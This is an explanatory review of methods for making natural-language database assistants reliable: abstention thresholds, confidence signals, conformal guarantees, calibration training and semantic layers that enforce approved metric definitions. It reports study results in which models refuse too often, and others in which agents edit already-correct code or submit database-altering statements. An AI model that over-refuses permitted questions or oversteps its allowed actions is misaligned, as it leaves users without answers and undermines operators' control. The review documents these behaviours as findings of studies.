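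Wu publishes no figures for accuracy, speed or use, so readers cannot tell how well the system worked. Wu regrets that the team never counted how many questions the system answered directly, how many needed further details, and how many it declined. It could have declined half of its users' questions or a twentieth. Wu's central claim, that visible refusals are better than unnoticed errors, has not been tested either. Wu suggests giving people the same questions on both kinds of system and counting how many errors they notice.

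Wu cites very low early scores on Spider 2.0 and BEAVER to support the design. Newer systems have made those scores obsolete, which weakens the case for a closed set where refusing questions causes serious problems. There is still some case for one, because a model that is right 95% of the time doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

### What replaced the system

Wu's team tried two alternatives that let a language model write the SQL. The first was a model trained on tens of thousands of questions paired with the queries the closed system had run for them. Its answers to common questions were usable, but the team never deployed it because its wrong answers looked the same as its right ones.

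The second, an assistant, did replace the closed system. It used tools to look up exact store names and convert phrases such as "three days ago" into dates in the company's calendar. The model then wrote a query, ran it and summarized the result. The assistant handled different languages and date formats better, and faster software cut its response time to an acceptable level, but the same question was no longer guaranteed to produce the same query.

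Wu presents this outcome as support for the original rule, because the database still did the arithmetic and the record of tool calls showed part of how the assistant had reached its answer. The first reason is weak because the rejected model also wrote SQL for a database to run. The record of tool calls was the clearer difference between the two. Wu also concludes that the winner did not have the broadest coverage, but Wu's own comparison of the three systems rates the winner's coverage as the broadest.

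More importantly, the replacement broke the rule, because a model that writes the query influences the value even if it does none of the arithmetic. Wu lists "fluent wrong answer" as the way the new system fails. Wu is clearer about why the tool-using assistant beat the trained model than about why the company accepted this risk after avoiding it for two years. Broader coverage is a plausible reason, but Wu does not give it.

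If building the system today, Wu would send questions that matched an approved template to the closed system and the rest to a tool-using assistant. The match would decide the route, so there would be no need to estimate confidence. The manager's October revenue would then come from a fixed query, while the answer to "Why did it fall?" would come from a query that a model had just written. Wu has not yet worked out how the software should show users that difference without making them distrust both answers.

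## Declining when confidence is low

Once a language model writes its own queries, the software can no longer use a list of approved questions to decide which answers to show. The alternative is statistical abstention, which means withholding an answer when its estimated chance of being right is below a threshold. The threshold can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but it is hard to estimate well the chance that an answer is right.

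### Setting the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining earns nothing. If an answer has a chance p of being right, showing it earns on average:

> p − (1 − p) × c

An assistant should answer only when the expected benefit is more than zero. This is the case when p, the probability that its answer is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If the harm equals the benefit, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets c to 0, which makes any guess worthwhile.

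A company can't measure c exactly, but it can estimate it by asking how many right answers it would give up to avoid one wrong one. The furniture manager might accept a low threshold for a figure to mention in conversation but want a much higher one for a figure in a budget. If declining makes the manager wait for an analyst, and that wait counts as a loss of d points, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). When c is 3 and d is 0.2, it falls from 75% to 70%.

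In practice, the software never knows p, and a filter based on an estimate makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 85 are right, and a filter blocks 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Errors among shown answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 85 | 15 | 100% | 15% | 85 − 15c |
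| With the filter | 76.5 | 3 | 79.5% | 3.8% | 76.5 − 3c |

The filter blocks 8.5 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so it raises the total score when 12c is more than 8.5, or when c exceeds about 0.71. The threshold rule gives the same result, because 41% of the 20.5 blocked answers were right, which is below c/(1 + c) whenever c exceeds about 0.71. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the filter raises the total from −65 to 46.5.

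The same filter is less useful for a more accurate assistant. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, the filter would block 9.5 right answers to stop 4 wrong ones, and it would be worth using only if c exceeded about 2.4.

### Penalties in TrustSQL

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, built a text-to-SQL benchmark around this kind of penalty. Half of its test questions are unanswerable, because they ask for missing data, outside knowledge or something SQL cannot do. The scoring is as follows:

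| Question | The system answers correctly | The system answers wrongly | The system declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable | Not possible | −c | 1 |

The benchmark reports the average of these points as a percentage. A system that declines every question scores 50%, whatever the penalty. Declining an unanswerable question earns a point, so the best confidence threshold for answering is slightly above c/(1 + c) whenever a question might be unanswerable.

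The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two systems. In one system, GPT-4o screened out questions it judged unanswerable and GPT-3.5 wrote queries for the rest. On questions about flights, this system scored 88.9% with no penalty and −2.5% with a penalty of 10 points per wrong answer. When GPT-4o also checked each query and rejected those it judged wrong, the score fell to 54.5% without the penalty but rose to 51.4% with it. A score of 51.4% is barely better than declining every question, and on the other three datasets this version did worse than declining them all.

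Some unanswerable questions got past both checks. One asked for the average "attendance capacity" of a set of concerts. The database recorded attendance but not capacity, so the system averaged the attendance column and returned 1,326.4. Current models would make fewer such mistakes.

### Estimating the chance of being right

**Token probabilities.** Software can combine the probabilities of a query's tokens into a score for the whole query. Multiplying them penalizes long queries, since 40 tokens at 98% each give 45%, so software often uses the average or the lowest token probability instead. Many tokens also have little bearing on the answer. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to formatting and more to joins and filters.

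Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is. If a model nearly always interprets "revenue" as the sum of list prices, it will write `SUM(list_price)` with high probability even at a company that defines revenue differently. Some vendors also don't reveal these probabilities to the software makers that use their models.

The software can prompt the model to state its confidence, which works with any model but often produces inflated numbers. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review its own queries, revise them if necessary and state its confidence. It reported at least 90% confidence for 99% of the queries, although fewer than half were correct. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier research that found rescaled token probabilities worked better than prompting a model to check itself.

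The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model declines to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini factual questions about obscure subjects. When the prompt gave no advice on declining, the model answered about 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29%, with an error rate of 22%. A small Llama model given the same instruction answered 0.2%.

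The researchers then added a request for stated confidence, principles about truthfulness, and payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. GPT-5 mini now answered 56% of the questions, with an error rate of 36%. Under these payoffs a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure, so a well-calibrated model would have had an error rate below 30%. The payoffs made the model more selective, but it did not follow the threshold rule accurately.

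**Agreement across runs.** Because a model selects tokens partly by chance, the software can ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers match. If nine of ten queries return $4.2 million, the confidence estimate is 90%. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. The software can compare the text of the queries, though differently worded queries may be equivalent. It can also compare their results, but queries with different meanings may happen to return the same number.

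Richardson compared these signals on 800 questions from the BIRD benchmark. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and its most frequent query was right 45% of the time. The scores below give the chance that a signal ranks a random right query above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Signal | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Agreement on the result | 0.61 |
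| Stated confidence, after the model revised its query | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities | 0.67 |
| Agreement on the exact query | 0.68 |
| Another model call that judges the query | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Judgments by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.82 |

The filter in the example of 100 answers would score 0.85 on this scale, better than anything in the table. Richardson's actual filters were much less useful. With a target of at most 30% errors, the best combination of signals answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. Agreement alone could not meet the target at any threshold.

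The judges did better because they compared the query with the question, whereas the other signals mostly measured how consistently the model wrote the query. Combining the two judges helped because they tended to make different mistakes. GPT-4o-mini is far less accurate than current models, so the coverage figures are out of date. The judges' advantage shrank when a stronger model wrote the queries and GPT-4o-mini judged them, which suggests that a judge should be at least as capable as the model it checks.

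### Reading a model's internal activations

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that can learn to recognize patterns in these numbers. Before the model writes any SQL, the LatentRefusal system uses a probe to predict whether the question is answerable.

Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, left the language model unchanged. They gave it a schema and a question, recorded the activations in one of its middle layers, and trained a probe on those activations, using questions that people had labelled as answerable or not. The schema takes up most of the prompt, but the evidence that a question is unanswerable may be a single word with no matching column, so they designed the probe to suppress irrelevant parts of the schema. The software declines to answer if the estimated probability that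 the question is answerable falls below a threshold.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the system refused. A perfect score is 100%. Across four benchmarks, the probe averaged 88.5% with Llama 3.1 8B and 88.8% with Qwen 3 8B. With Qwen, asking the model to assess itself averaged 68.0%, and comparing ten sampled answers averaged 70.0%. An earlier, simpler probe reached 84.6%, so most of the gain over those two methods comes from reading the activations, and the new design adds about four points.

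Scores were about 99% on a private set of business questions in Chinese and about 80% on a benchmark of ambiguous questions. One of the four benchmarks tests reading comprehension and involves no databases. The probe adds about 2 milliseconds to a step that takes about 52 milliseconds, and training it takes only about 300 labelled examples.

The software maker needs access to the model's activations, which usually means running an open model on its own computers, and must retrain the probe for each new subject area. Ren and colleagues found that the probe sometimes missed questions in which a column name was close in meaning but wrong, such as "revenue" for "gross profit". The furniture manager's question about profit margin is similar, since the database has prices but no costs. A probe for answerable questions also does not protect against grain errors, because a question like "How many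 repair orders did we close in October?" is answerable.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

The methods so far give estimates without guaranteeing how often they will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, adds such a guarantee by using past cases with known answers to set the cut-off. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* for the step in which a model lists the tables and columns a query will need.

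The model writes this list token by token. Token probabilities were no help, because the researchers had trained the model for this task and it gave nearly all its choices a probability close to 1, whether they were right or wrong. They trained small classifiers on the model's activations instead, to detect the token at which a list first goes wrong. The guarantee works as follows:

1. The researchers set aside some tokens that they have already labelled "correct" or "error".
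2. They record how much probability the classifier gives to the true label of each one, and choose a cut-off that at least 90% of the true labels pass.
3. For each new token, the software keeps every label that passes the cut-off. If "error" is among them, the software stops and declines or asks the user.

If the new token comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, its true label has at least a 90% chance of passing too. The system combines classifiers from several layers, which lowers this guarantee to 80%.

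The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that the mix of questions stays the same after calibration. This condition could fail if the company adds tables, or if users start asking about returns after the researchers have calibrated the system on questions about sales. The guarantee is also only an average, so it could hold overall while the system does badly on questions about refunds. Since most tokens are correct, an average over all tokens does not by itself ensure that the system catches the rare errors. In the tests, however, the share of errors it caught stayed above the guaranteed level.

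On BIRD, the system chose tables for 68% of the questions and got 98.9% of those exactly right. When it had to answer every question, the same model was right 79.7% of the time. About 40% of the refusals were unnecessary, because the model would have chosen correctly.

The researchers also tested a version that asked a person whether a doubtful table or column was relevant. This raised the accuracy of the table and column choices to about 96% or 97%, but the SQL that a small model then wrote was right only 64.7% of the time by BIRD's answer key. Even with perfect choices, it was right only 66.2% of the time. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the shortfall, but a query can use the right columns and still compute the wrong thing, and the guarantee does not cover the writing of the SQL.

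Other researchers have applied conformal methods to the final answer, where the error guarantee depends on how they decide which past answers were correct. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) set a threshold meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions, not counting refusals as wrong. They followed common practice and labelled a query correct if its result matched the reference result on one database. Two SQL experts who had not seen those labels then judged that one model answered 20.0% of all questions wrongly and another 17.2%.

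The labels were too lenient because a faulty query, like the repair shop's, can return the right result on one set of data. Even if the 10% limit held, users would see a higher error rate, because they see only the answers that the software shows. If an assistant answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those wrong, 20% of the answers users see are wrong.

### When every run makes the same mistake

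Agreement across runs is a poor guide to accuracy when a model misunderstands the question in the same way each time. If the prompt does not define revenue, all ten runs may add up list prices and return $5.1 million, and the software would report full agreement on a wrong figure.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) documented this problem in coding agents, which are language models that edit software. Mehta had four models each try to fix 50 bugs, five times per bug, and checked the fixes with the projects' own tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% passed. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its fixes failed.

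The measurements support the claim that the wrong fixes shared an approach across runs, but not Mehta's stronger claim that they were nearly identical. For GPT-5's 19 consistent failures, the text of the fixes overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.85 compared with 0.53. Any two fixes for the same bug are likely to have more in common than fixes for different bugs, so this comparison exaggerates the effect. A better comparison is with GPT-5's fixes for all 50 bugs, including those it solved, which had an average similarity of 0.29 on what appears to be the same text measure. Its failed fixes were about as consistent as its fixes in general, so consistency would have given little warning that a fix was wrong.

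Asking GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing barely changed its success rate, which went from 44.4% to 46.0%. Mehta also gave the models reports of bugs that were already fixed, where the right response was to change nothing. All four models changed the code, which was already correct, in at least 60% of runs. An assistant might similarly write a query for a question that has no answer.

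Richardson found a similar pattern in text-to-SQL. Agreement among the model's answers was a worse guide on simple queries than on complicated ones, because the model more often gave the same wrong answer every time on the simple ones. Disagreement is still a useful warning. In TrustSQL, a system that answered only when five runs agreed scored between 30% and 45% with the 10-point penalty, while most other systems scored below zero on at least one dataset. But a system that declined every question scored higher than the one that required agreement.

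Combining several signals does not solve the problem if they all measure consistency. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate, a filter that blocks poorly supported answers, using three measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **A** is the agreement among three replies to the same question.
- **P** is how much the reply stays the same when the software rephrases the question.
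- **C** is the share of the reply's main words that appear in the supplied text.

The gate calculates a shortfall in support, 1 − (A + P + C)/3, and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55. The test had 50 questions, including ten for which two sources gave contradictory answers. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gate let through wrong answers to seven of these ten. The models picked one source and repeated its answer. In these cases A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even the lowest of these values give a shortfall of 0.54, just under the limit.

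When Hintsanen also instructed the models to decline if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no such errors on the 50 questions, but each declined one of the ten it should have answered. Both models had the same results with the instruction alone, without the gate. The gate was more useful for the older GPT-3.5. In a separate test of 100 questions with no supporting text, GPT-3.5 declined 62 with the instruction alone and all 100 with both.

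These were small tests of old models, but the conflict they created also occurs in company data. If two tables give different revenue totals, a model that always uses the same table will look consistent. An instruction to check for conflicting sources can help only if both tables are in the prompt.

### Training models to decline

Developers can also build the penalty into training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* with a small Qwen model of 4 billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems. They put a confidence threshold t in each prompt and gave the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule with c equal to t/(1 − t).

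It did not work. The model's refusals hardly changed with the threshold, and it declined too often even when the prompt set no penalty for errors. The researchers then had the model always answer and state a confidence p, with this reward:

> 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If a model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. The model therefore does best by stating its confidence accurately, and the software can apply any threshold afterwards without retraining it.

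On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the researchers measured how much declining improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds and expressed as a logarithm. The small model trained with this reward scored 0.802, a version that stated a confidence for each step scored 0.806, and GPT-5 scored 0.207. Training for calibration did not reduce accuracy, which was 39.5% for the first version and 36.1% for the same model with ordinary training. GPT-5 was worse at identifying its mistakes but made far fewer of them, solving 68.0% of the problems.

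Some of this ability carried over to factual questions, which the training did not include. The chance that the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%, compared with 84% for GPT-5. Its calibration error fell by nearly half, to about the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 45 percentage points.

In October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training a model to decline with training a separate selector to judge its answers. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trivia questions, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. Rewarding the model itself gave inconsistent results across 12 training runs. The selector, which learned from 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, did better than a filter based on the original model's confidence:

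| Questions | Method | Coverage | Errors among shown answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | Original confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trivia, as in training | Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| A different question set | Original confidence filter | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| A different question set | Learned selector | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On the different question set, only 57% of the selector's answers were right. This is below both thresholds, so declining every question would have scored higher. Automatic grading had marked some valid answers wrong, but even after a partial human review, the selector did not clearly score higher than declining every question.

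Richardson's results for text-to-SQL also show that learned filters transfer poorly. Models trained to judge queries had ranking scores of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but only about 0.66 on new ones. A company that wants such a filter would therefore do best to train it on its own users' questions, with answers its analysts have checked. The labels matter as much as the quantity of data, because if the analysts' reference queries add up list prices, the filter will learn to approve the $5.1 million.

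## Tying answers to approved definitions and data

A confidence filter can withhold a doubtful revenue figure, but it cannot supply the company's definition of revenue. Grounding addresses that problem by tying an answer to data, definitions or computed results that someone can point to. Software makers do this with three degrees of strictness:

- They show the model relevant material, such as table descriptions or a company manual, and leave it to find and apply the right rule.
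- They give the model approved definitions, such as the formula for revenue. The model still writes the query and may not follow them.
- They have ordinary code compare the query with the definitions and reject it if it breaks them.

### What a semantic layer contains

The entry for revenue in the furniture company's semantic layer might look like this:

```yaml
revenue:
  synonyms: [sales, turnover]
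  table: orders
  grain: one row per order
  formula: SUM(discounted_amount - refund)
  date: order_date
  required_filters: none
  group_by: [region, product_line, month]
```

The formula rules out using list prices, and the date entry rules out counting by invoice date. The last line lists the approved breakdowns. Other parts of the layer list the permitted links between tables.

Many metrics also require filters that column names don't indicate. In Pillai's car-dealership data, "service revenue" includes only posted bill lines, on closed repair orders, for retail customers, at active dealers.

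*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes between a context form and a runtime form of semantic layer. In the context form, the layer is a document that the model reads before writing SQL. In the runtime form, which Looker uses, code writes the SQL from the layer's definitions, so a request for an undefined metric produces an error.

In either form, an approved definition can be misleading. A sample in Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* defines profit as the sale amount minus the cost and lists "earnings" and "net income" as synonyms. Net income normally also subtracts overheads, interest and tax. A manager who asked for net income would get a figure that was too high, even though the assistant followed the definition exactly.

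### Queries that people have verified

A store of verified queries pairs whole questions with SQL that a person has checked. In Snowflake's version, an entry can also record who verified the query and when. The sample entry contains a question about last month's profit from California, with SQL that adds up the `profit` metric for California rows between set start and end dates.

If a user asks a similar question, perhaps about Illinois, the assistant uses the stored query as a guide to write a new one. Nobody has verified the new query, so this method offers less protection than a closed set of questions, in which code fills in a fixed template. Snowflake warns that incorrect entries can make the assistant less accurate.

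Verified queries can also improve the semantic layer. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* gives the example of a query that counts last month's active users. The SQL has to include a condition that defines "active", and the software can suggest adding that condition to the semantic layer as a reusable filter. The software also suggests common questions from past use for people to verify.

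### What written definitions add

Rumiantsau and Fokeev measured how definitions affect a model's answers when the model only reads them. They wrote 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables, and excluded one because its reference query was too demanding to run. Three models answered each question twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document of definitions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe the document as 4 KB but also give its length as 8,969 characters. The models had one attempt each time and no tools.

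| Model | Correct with the schema only | Correct with the definitions added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The gains of 17 to 23 percentage points were much larger than the differences between models. Many came from facts that the schema did not contain. For example, the inventory table recorded the stock of each product in each store every day. Without the document, models often added up the daily figures and reported about 1,000 times the correct stock. They also interpreted "last quarter" relative to today's date and found no sales, because the data ended in 2009.

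With the document, Opus 4.7 got 22 more questions right but 5 others wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Many of the remaining errors involved calculations that the document did not define, such as percentiles and correlations.

Both researchers work at Cube, which sells a semantic layer. An analyst who already knew the dataset wrote the document, so a company's first draft might help less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own, under both conditions, so bias towards its own answers is unlikely to explain the gain.

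*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Rumiantsau, Vertsel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with one of the same authors, compared a semantic layer with fine-tuning, the further training of a model on examples from the subject. On questions about calculated metrics, it reported error rates of 7.5% with the semantic layer, 27.9% after fine-tuning and 38.9% with neither. The study used private marketing data and much older models.

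### Why a manual in the prompt may not be enough

A company may already have its rules in a manual, and pasting that into the prompt would be easier than writing definitions. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tested this on DABStep, a benchmark about card payments. Most of its hard questions depend on complicated rules for transaction fees. Ye gave four models the rules in different ways:

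| What the model received | GLM 5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Schema tools, with the whole manual in the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Lookup tools, with the definitions left blank | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| Lookup tools, with the definitions filled in | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

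The figures are the shares of hard questions answered correctly. With the definitions left blank, the tools and the instruction to look things up before writing SQL raised the two stronger models' scores by 14 or 15 points, but filling in the definitions added at least 26 points for every model.

One question was about the average fee on a €50 credit transaction. In the table of fee rules, a blank in the "credit" column means a rule applies to all transactions. The manual explains this, but the model with the manual in its prompt left out the rows with a blank there and answered 0.353053. The model that looked up the definition of fees included them and got the correct answer, 0.352294.

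Ye argues that a rule is easier to apply when the model has just looked it up than when it is somewhere in a manual of about 22,000 characters. That is plausible, but the definitions were also clearer than the manual, because Ye had used the data to settle some points that the manual left unclear. One of these points affected the answers to 87 of 97 questions in the main families. The test therefore does not separate the effect of clearer rules from the effect of looking them up.

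The definitions gave no detectable advantage over the manual on the few hard questions that did not concern fees. A company that defines its sales metrics carefully should not expect those definitions to improve answers about staffing.

### How GROUND checks a query

A model can look up the right definition and still misapply it. Pillai's GROUND therefore adds code that checks the query before the database runs it. The process has six steps:

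1. The model identifies the metric, breakdown and period in the question, and anything ambiguous.
2. Code builds a prompt with the approved metrics, permitted joins, required filters and a glossary, along with a rule stating which records the user may see. Pillai calls this retrieval, but the version tested included the whole semantic layer every time.
3. The model matches the user's words to an approved metric and its level of detail.
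4. The model returns either SQL or a refusal. A refusal must ask for clarification or reject an undefined metric, an unknown table or metric, or an unsupported breakdown.
5. Code checks the SQL. If it fails, the software sends the model a list of the problems and asks it to correct the query or decline. It can do this up to three times.
6. The user receives the answer with the SQL, definitions and filters behind it.

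The code compares the text of the query with the semantic layer and checks that:

- every table and column exists
- the formula matches the approved one
- every join is on the approved list
- counts and averages of orders count each order once
- all the metric's required filters are present
- the user's access rule is present and nothing in the query widens it
- a question about a period has a date filter, and the query does not fetch every column of a large table

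These checks would catch the repair shop's query that counted bill lines as orders, but they cannot confirm that a query answers the user's question. An earlier version of GROUND wrote a query that searched for "Q4 2025" in a column that stored the value as "2025-Q4". The query followed the governance rules but returned no result. Pillai then added a date-handling rule to the semantic layer, so the system was partly tuned on a question that remained in the test.

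### The 100-question test

Pillai compared GROUND with three simpler systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8. One received only the schema, another received table and column descriptions that software selected by keyword, and the third received approved definitions of metrics and breakdowns. Pillai tested the systems with questions about invented car dealership data, 82 that they should answer and 18 that they should decline.

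| | Schema only | Selected descriptions | Definitions | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions with a query that ran | 95% | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Wrong or invented metric | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Invalid join | 12% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong grain | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing filter | 78% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Access rule broken | 78% | 53% | 35% | 0% |
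| Questions correctly declined | 16 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Average tokens per question | 2,140 | 1,574 | 6,102 | 10,714 |

The error rates are shares of all 100 questions. None of the systems referred to tables or columns that did not exist. Selecting only some of the descriptions saved tokens but often left out a table the model needed, which led to broken queries and unnecessary refusals.

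The four GROUND answers marked wrong were arguably acceptable. One had the right numbers in a different layout, and the other three answered questions that did not name a year, although the reference answers assumed 2025. GROUND correctly declined only one more question than the schema-only system did.

GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only system and took about 1.3 times as long, at 7.8 seconds per question. Most of the extra tokens came from the semantic layer in the prompt. That text barely changes between questions, so reusing a stored copy of the processed prompt could reduce the overhead.

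### Whether enforcement made the difference

Pillai concludes that definitions make metrics more accurate but that only enforcement makes a system comply with access rules. The test does not establish this, because GROUND also had more information than the other systems.

When the manager of the West region asked "What was service revenue last month?", the schema-only system omitted all four required filters and returned revenue for every region. It had been given the user's identity, but not the filters or the rule limiting which records that manager could see. The system with definitions was given the filters and applied them every time, but it was not given the access rule either. Its 35% violation rate shows that a model does not reliably infer a rule missing from its input.

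Only GROUND received the access rules, the permitted joins, and the glossary's guidance on dates, ambiguous terms and undefined metrics. It was also the only system that could retry, but it revised its query on only 9 of the 82 questions. Without retries, it would therefore have had detectable errors on at most 9 questions, compared with 40 for the system that had only definitions. The information in the prompt probably accounts for most of the improvement.

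The zeros in the table are also less impressive than they look, because Pillai used the same checks to correct GROUND's queries and to score them. Any query that passed the checks in the retry loop was bound to pass them again in scoring, and a mistake the checks could not detect would not be counted. The accuracy score is more informative because it compares the queries' results with those of reference queries, although Pillai generated most of the reference queries from the same semantic layer.

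Pillai could have isolated the effect of enforcement by giving another system the whole GROUND prompt and switching off only the checks and retries. Ye's experiment provides some related evidence. Models with no stated rules against changing the database submitted 166 statements that would have changed it, and on two questions they did change it. Models whose prompts listed the forbidden operations submitted none, so the code for blocking such statements had nothing to block. Those models also had different tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not try to change the database under either condition.

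Enforcement is still worthwhile where a single violation could do serious harm, because nine of GROUND's queries failed at least one check even though the model had the relevant rules. Database permissions are the safest way to enforce access rules, so checking the query text is more useful for metric formulas and filters, which permissions do not cover.

### Vehicle-safety data

Pillai repeated the comparison on real data from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, including 271,718 consumer complaints about vehicles. Pillai added eight approved metrics and a rule that each manufacturer's analysts could see only complaints about their own company. The test used 40 questions, and Pillai wrote their reference queries by hand instead of generating them from the semantic layer.

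GROUND answered all the answerable questions correctly, but scored about 97% when Pillai repeated the test. The schema-only system scored 65%, the one with selected descriptions 62% and the one with definitions 68%. The system with definitions left out no filters, but it still broke the access rule on 33% of questions because it again lacked the rule.

Because the reference queries were handwritten, this is stronger evidence that the GROUND package as a whole improves accuracy, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from enforcement and how much from the extra information.

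### Harder questions on four models

Pillai then wrote 40 questions designed to make GROUND fail. Sixteen asked for plausible but undefined metrics, such as an "injury rate" or a "complaint severity index". The glossary listed some undefined metrics that the model should refuse, but not these, so the model had to detect that they were missing from the approved list. Other questions used everyday names such as "Chevy", where the data had "CHEVROLET", or asked for records the user could not see.

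The table compares GROUND's average over three runs with the average of the schema-only system and the one with selected descriptions, each run once:

| Model | Accuracy, simpler systems | Accuracy, GROUND | Metric errors, simpler systems | Metric errors, GROUND | Correct refusals, simpler systems | Correct refusals, GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 86% | 55% | 7.5% | 76% | 86% |
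| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 91% | 59% | 4% | 64% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 60% | 48% | 1% | 50% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 25% | 70% | 4% | 12% | 71% |

GROUND had no missing filters or access violations with any of the four models, while the simpler systems omitted filters on 41% to 48% of questions and broke access rules on 7.5% to 13%. But GROUND did not make the two weaker models more accurate. With GPT-5.2, the share of answerable questions that produced a working query fell from 87% to 68%. Llama had a similar drop, which Pillai attributes partly to the long prompt.

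The weaker models did better on the 40 ordinary questions about vehicle safety. With GROUND, GPT-5.2 answered 83% correctly and Llama 75%, while the simpler systems scored between 53% and 68% across all models. A long set of definitions can therefore help a weaker model with routine questions but be more than it can handle on difficult ones.

In all three runs, Opus 4.8 mistakenly wrote its own growth formula when a question asked for a year-over-year change, a metric the semantic layer did not define. The checks did not stop it because they could only compare approved metrics with their formulas and catch names on the list of undefined metrics. They relied on the model to recognize any other undefined metric. Opus 4.8's metric error rate was 7.5%, or 3 of the 40 questions.

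Some companies would accept that answer, since the yearly change in an approved count is a standard calculation, and they can add the formula to the semantic layer. Companies that don't want it need a check that rejects every calculation outside the approved list, which would also block some harmless ones.

### When code writes the SQL

The runtime form of a semantic layer avoids many of these errors. dbt Labs, which sells one, compared it with ordinary text-to-SQL on 11 questions about an insurance company, asking each question 20 times (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026, *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*). At first, the layer covered only eight of the questions. With the layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex got those eight right every time and could not answer the other three. With text-to-SQL, each model scored 64.5% across all 11 questions.

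The researchers then had a language model add three tables, which brought all 11 questions within the layer's scope. With the layer, accuracy rose to 98.2% for Sonnet and 100% for GPT-5.3 Codex; with text-to-SQL, it rose to 90.0% and 84.1%, respectively. Better-organized tables therefore helped even when the model wrote its own SQL.

Ganz and Perigaud also claim that the semantic layer never silently returns wrong data. This claim is too strong, because the code ensures only that the SQL matches the metric and breakdown that the model selected. If the manager asks about revenue and the model selects the number of orders, the code will calculate the number of orders correctly, but that won't answer the manager's question.

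*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) tested a more flexible version on a larger set of questions about the same insurance data. One table in the database links policies to both their holders and the agents who sold them, with a code for each role. A query that omits the code can confuse holders with agents. In Ai's system, the model chooses from a short list of approved concepts and routes between tables, and the software adds the role codes, joins and totals. If the choices do not form a valid query, the system refuses and can try once more.

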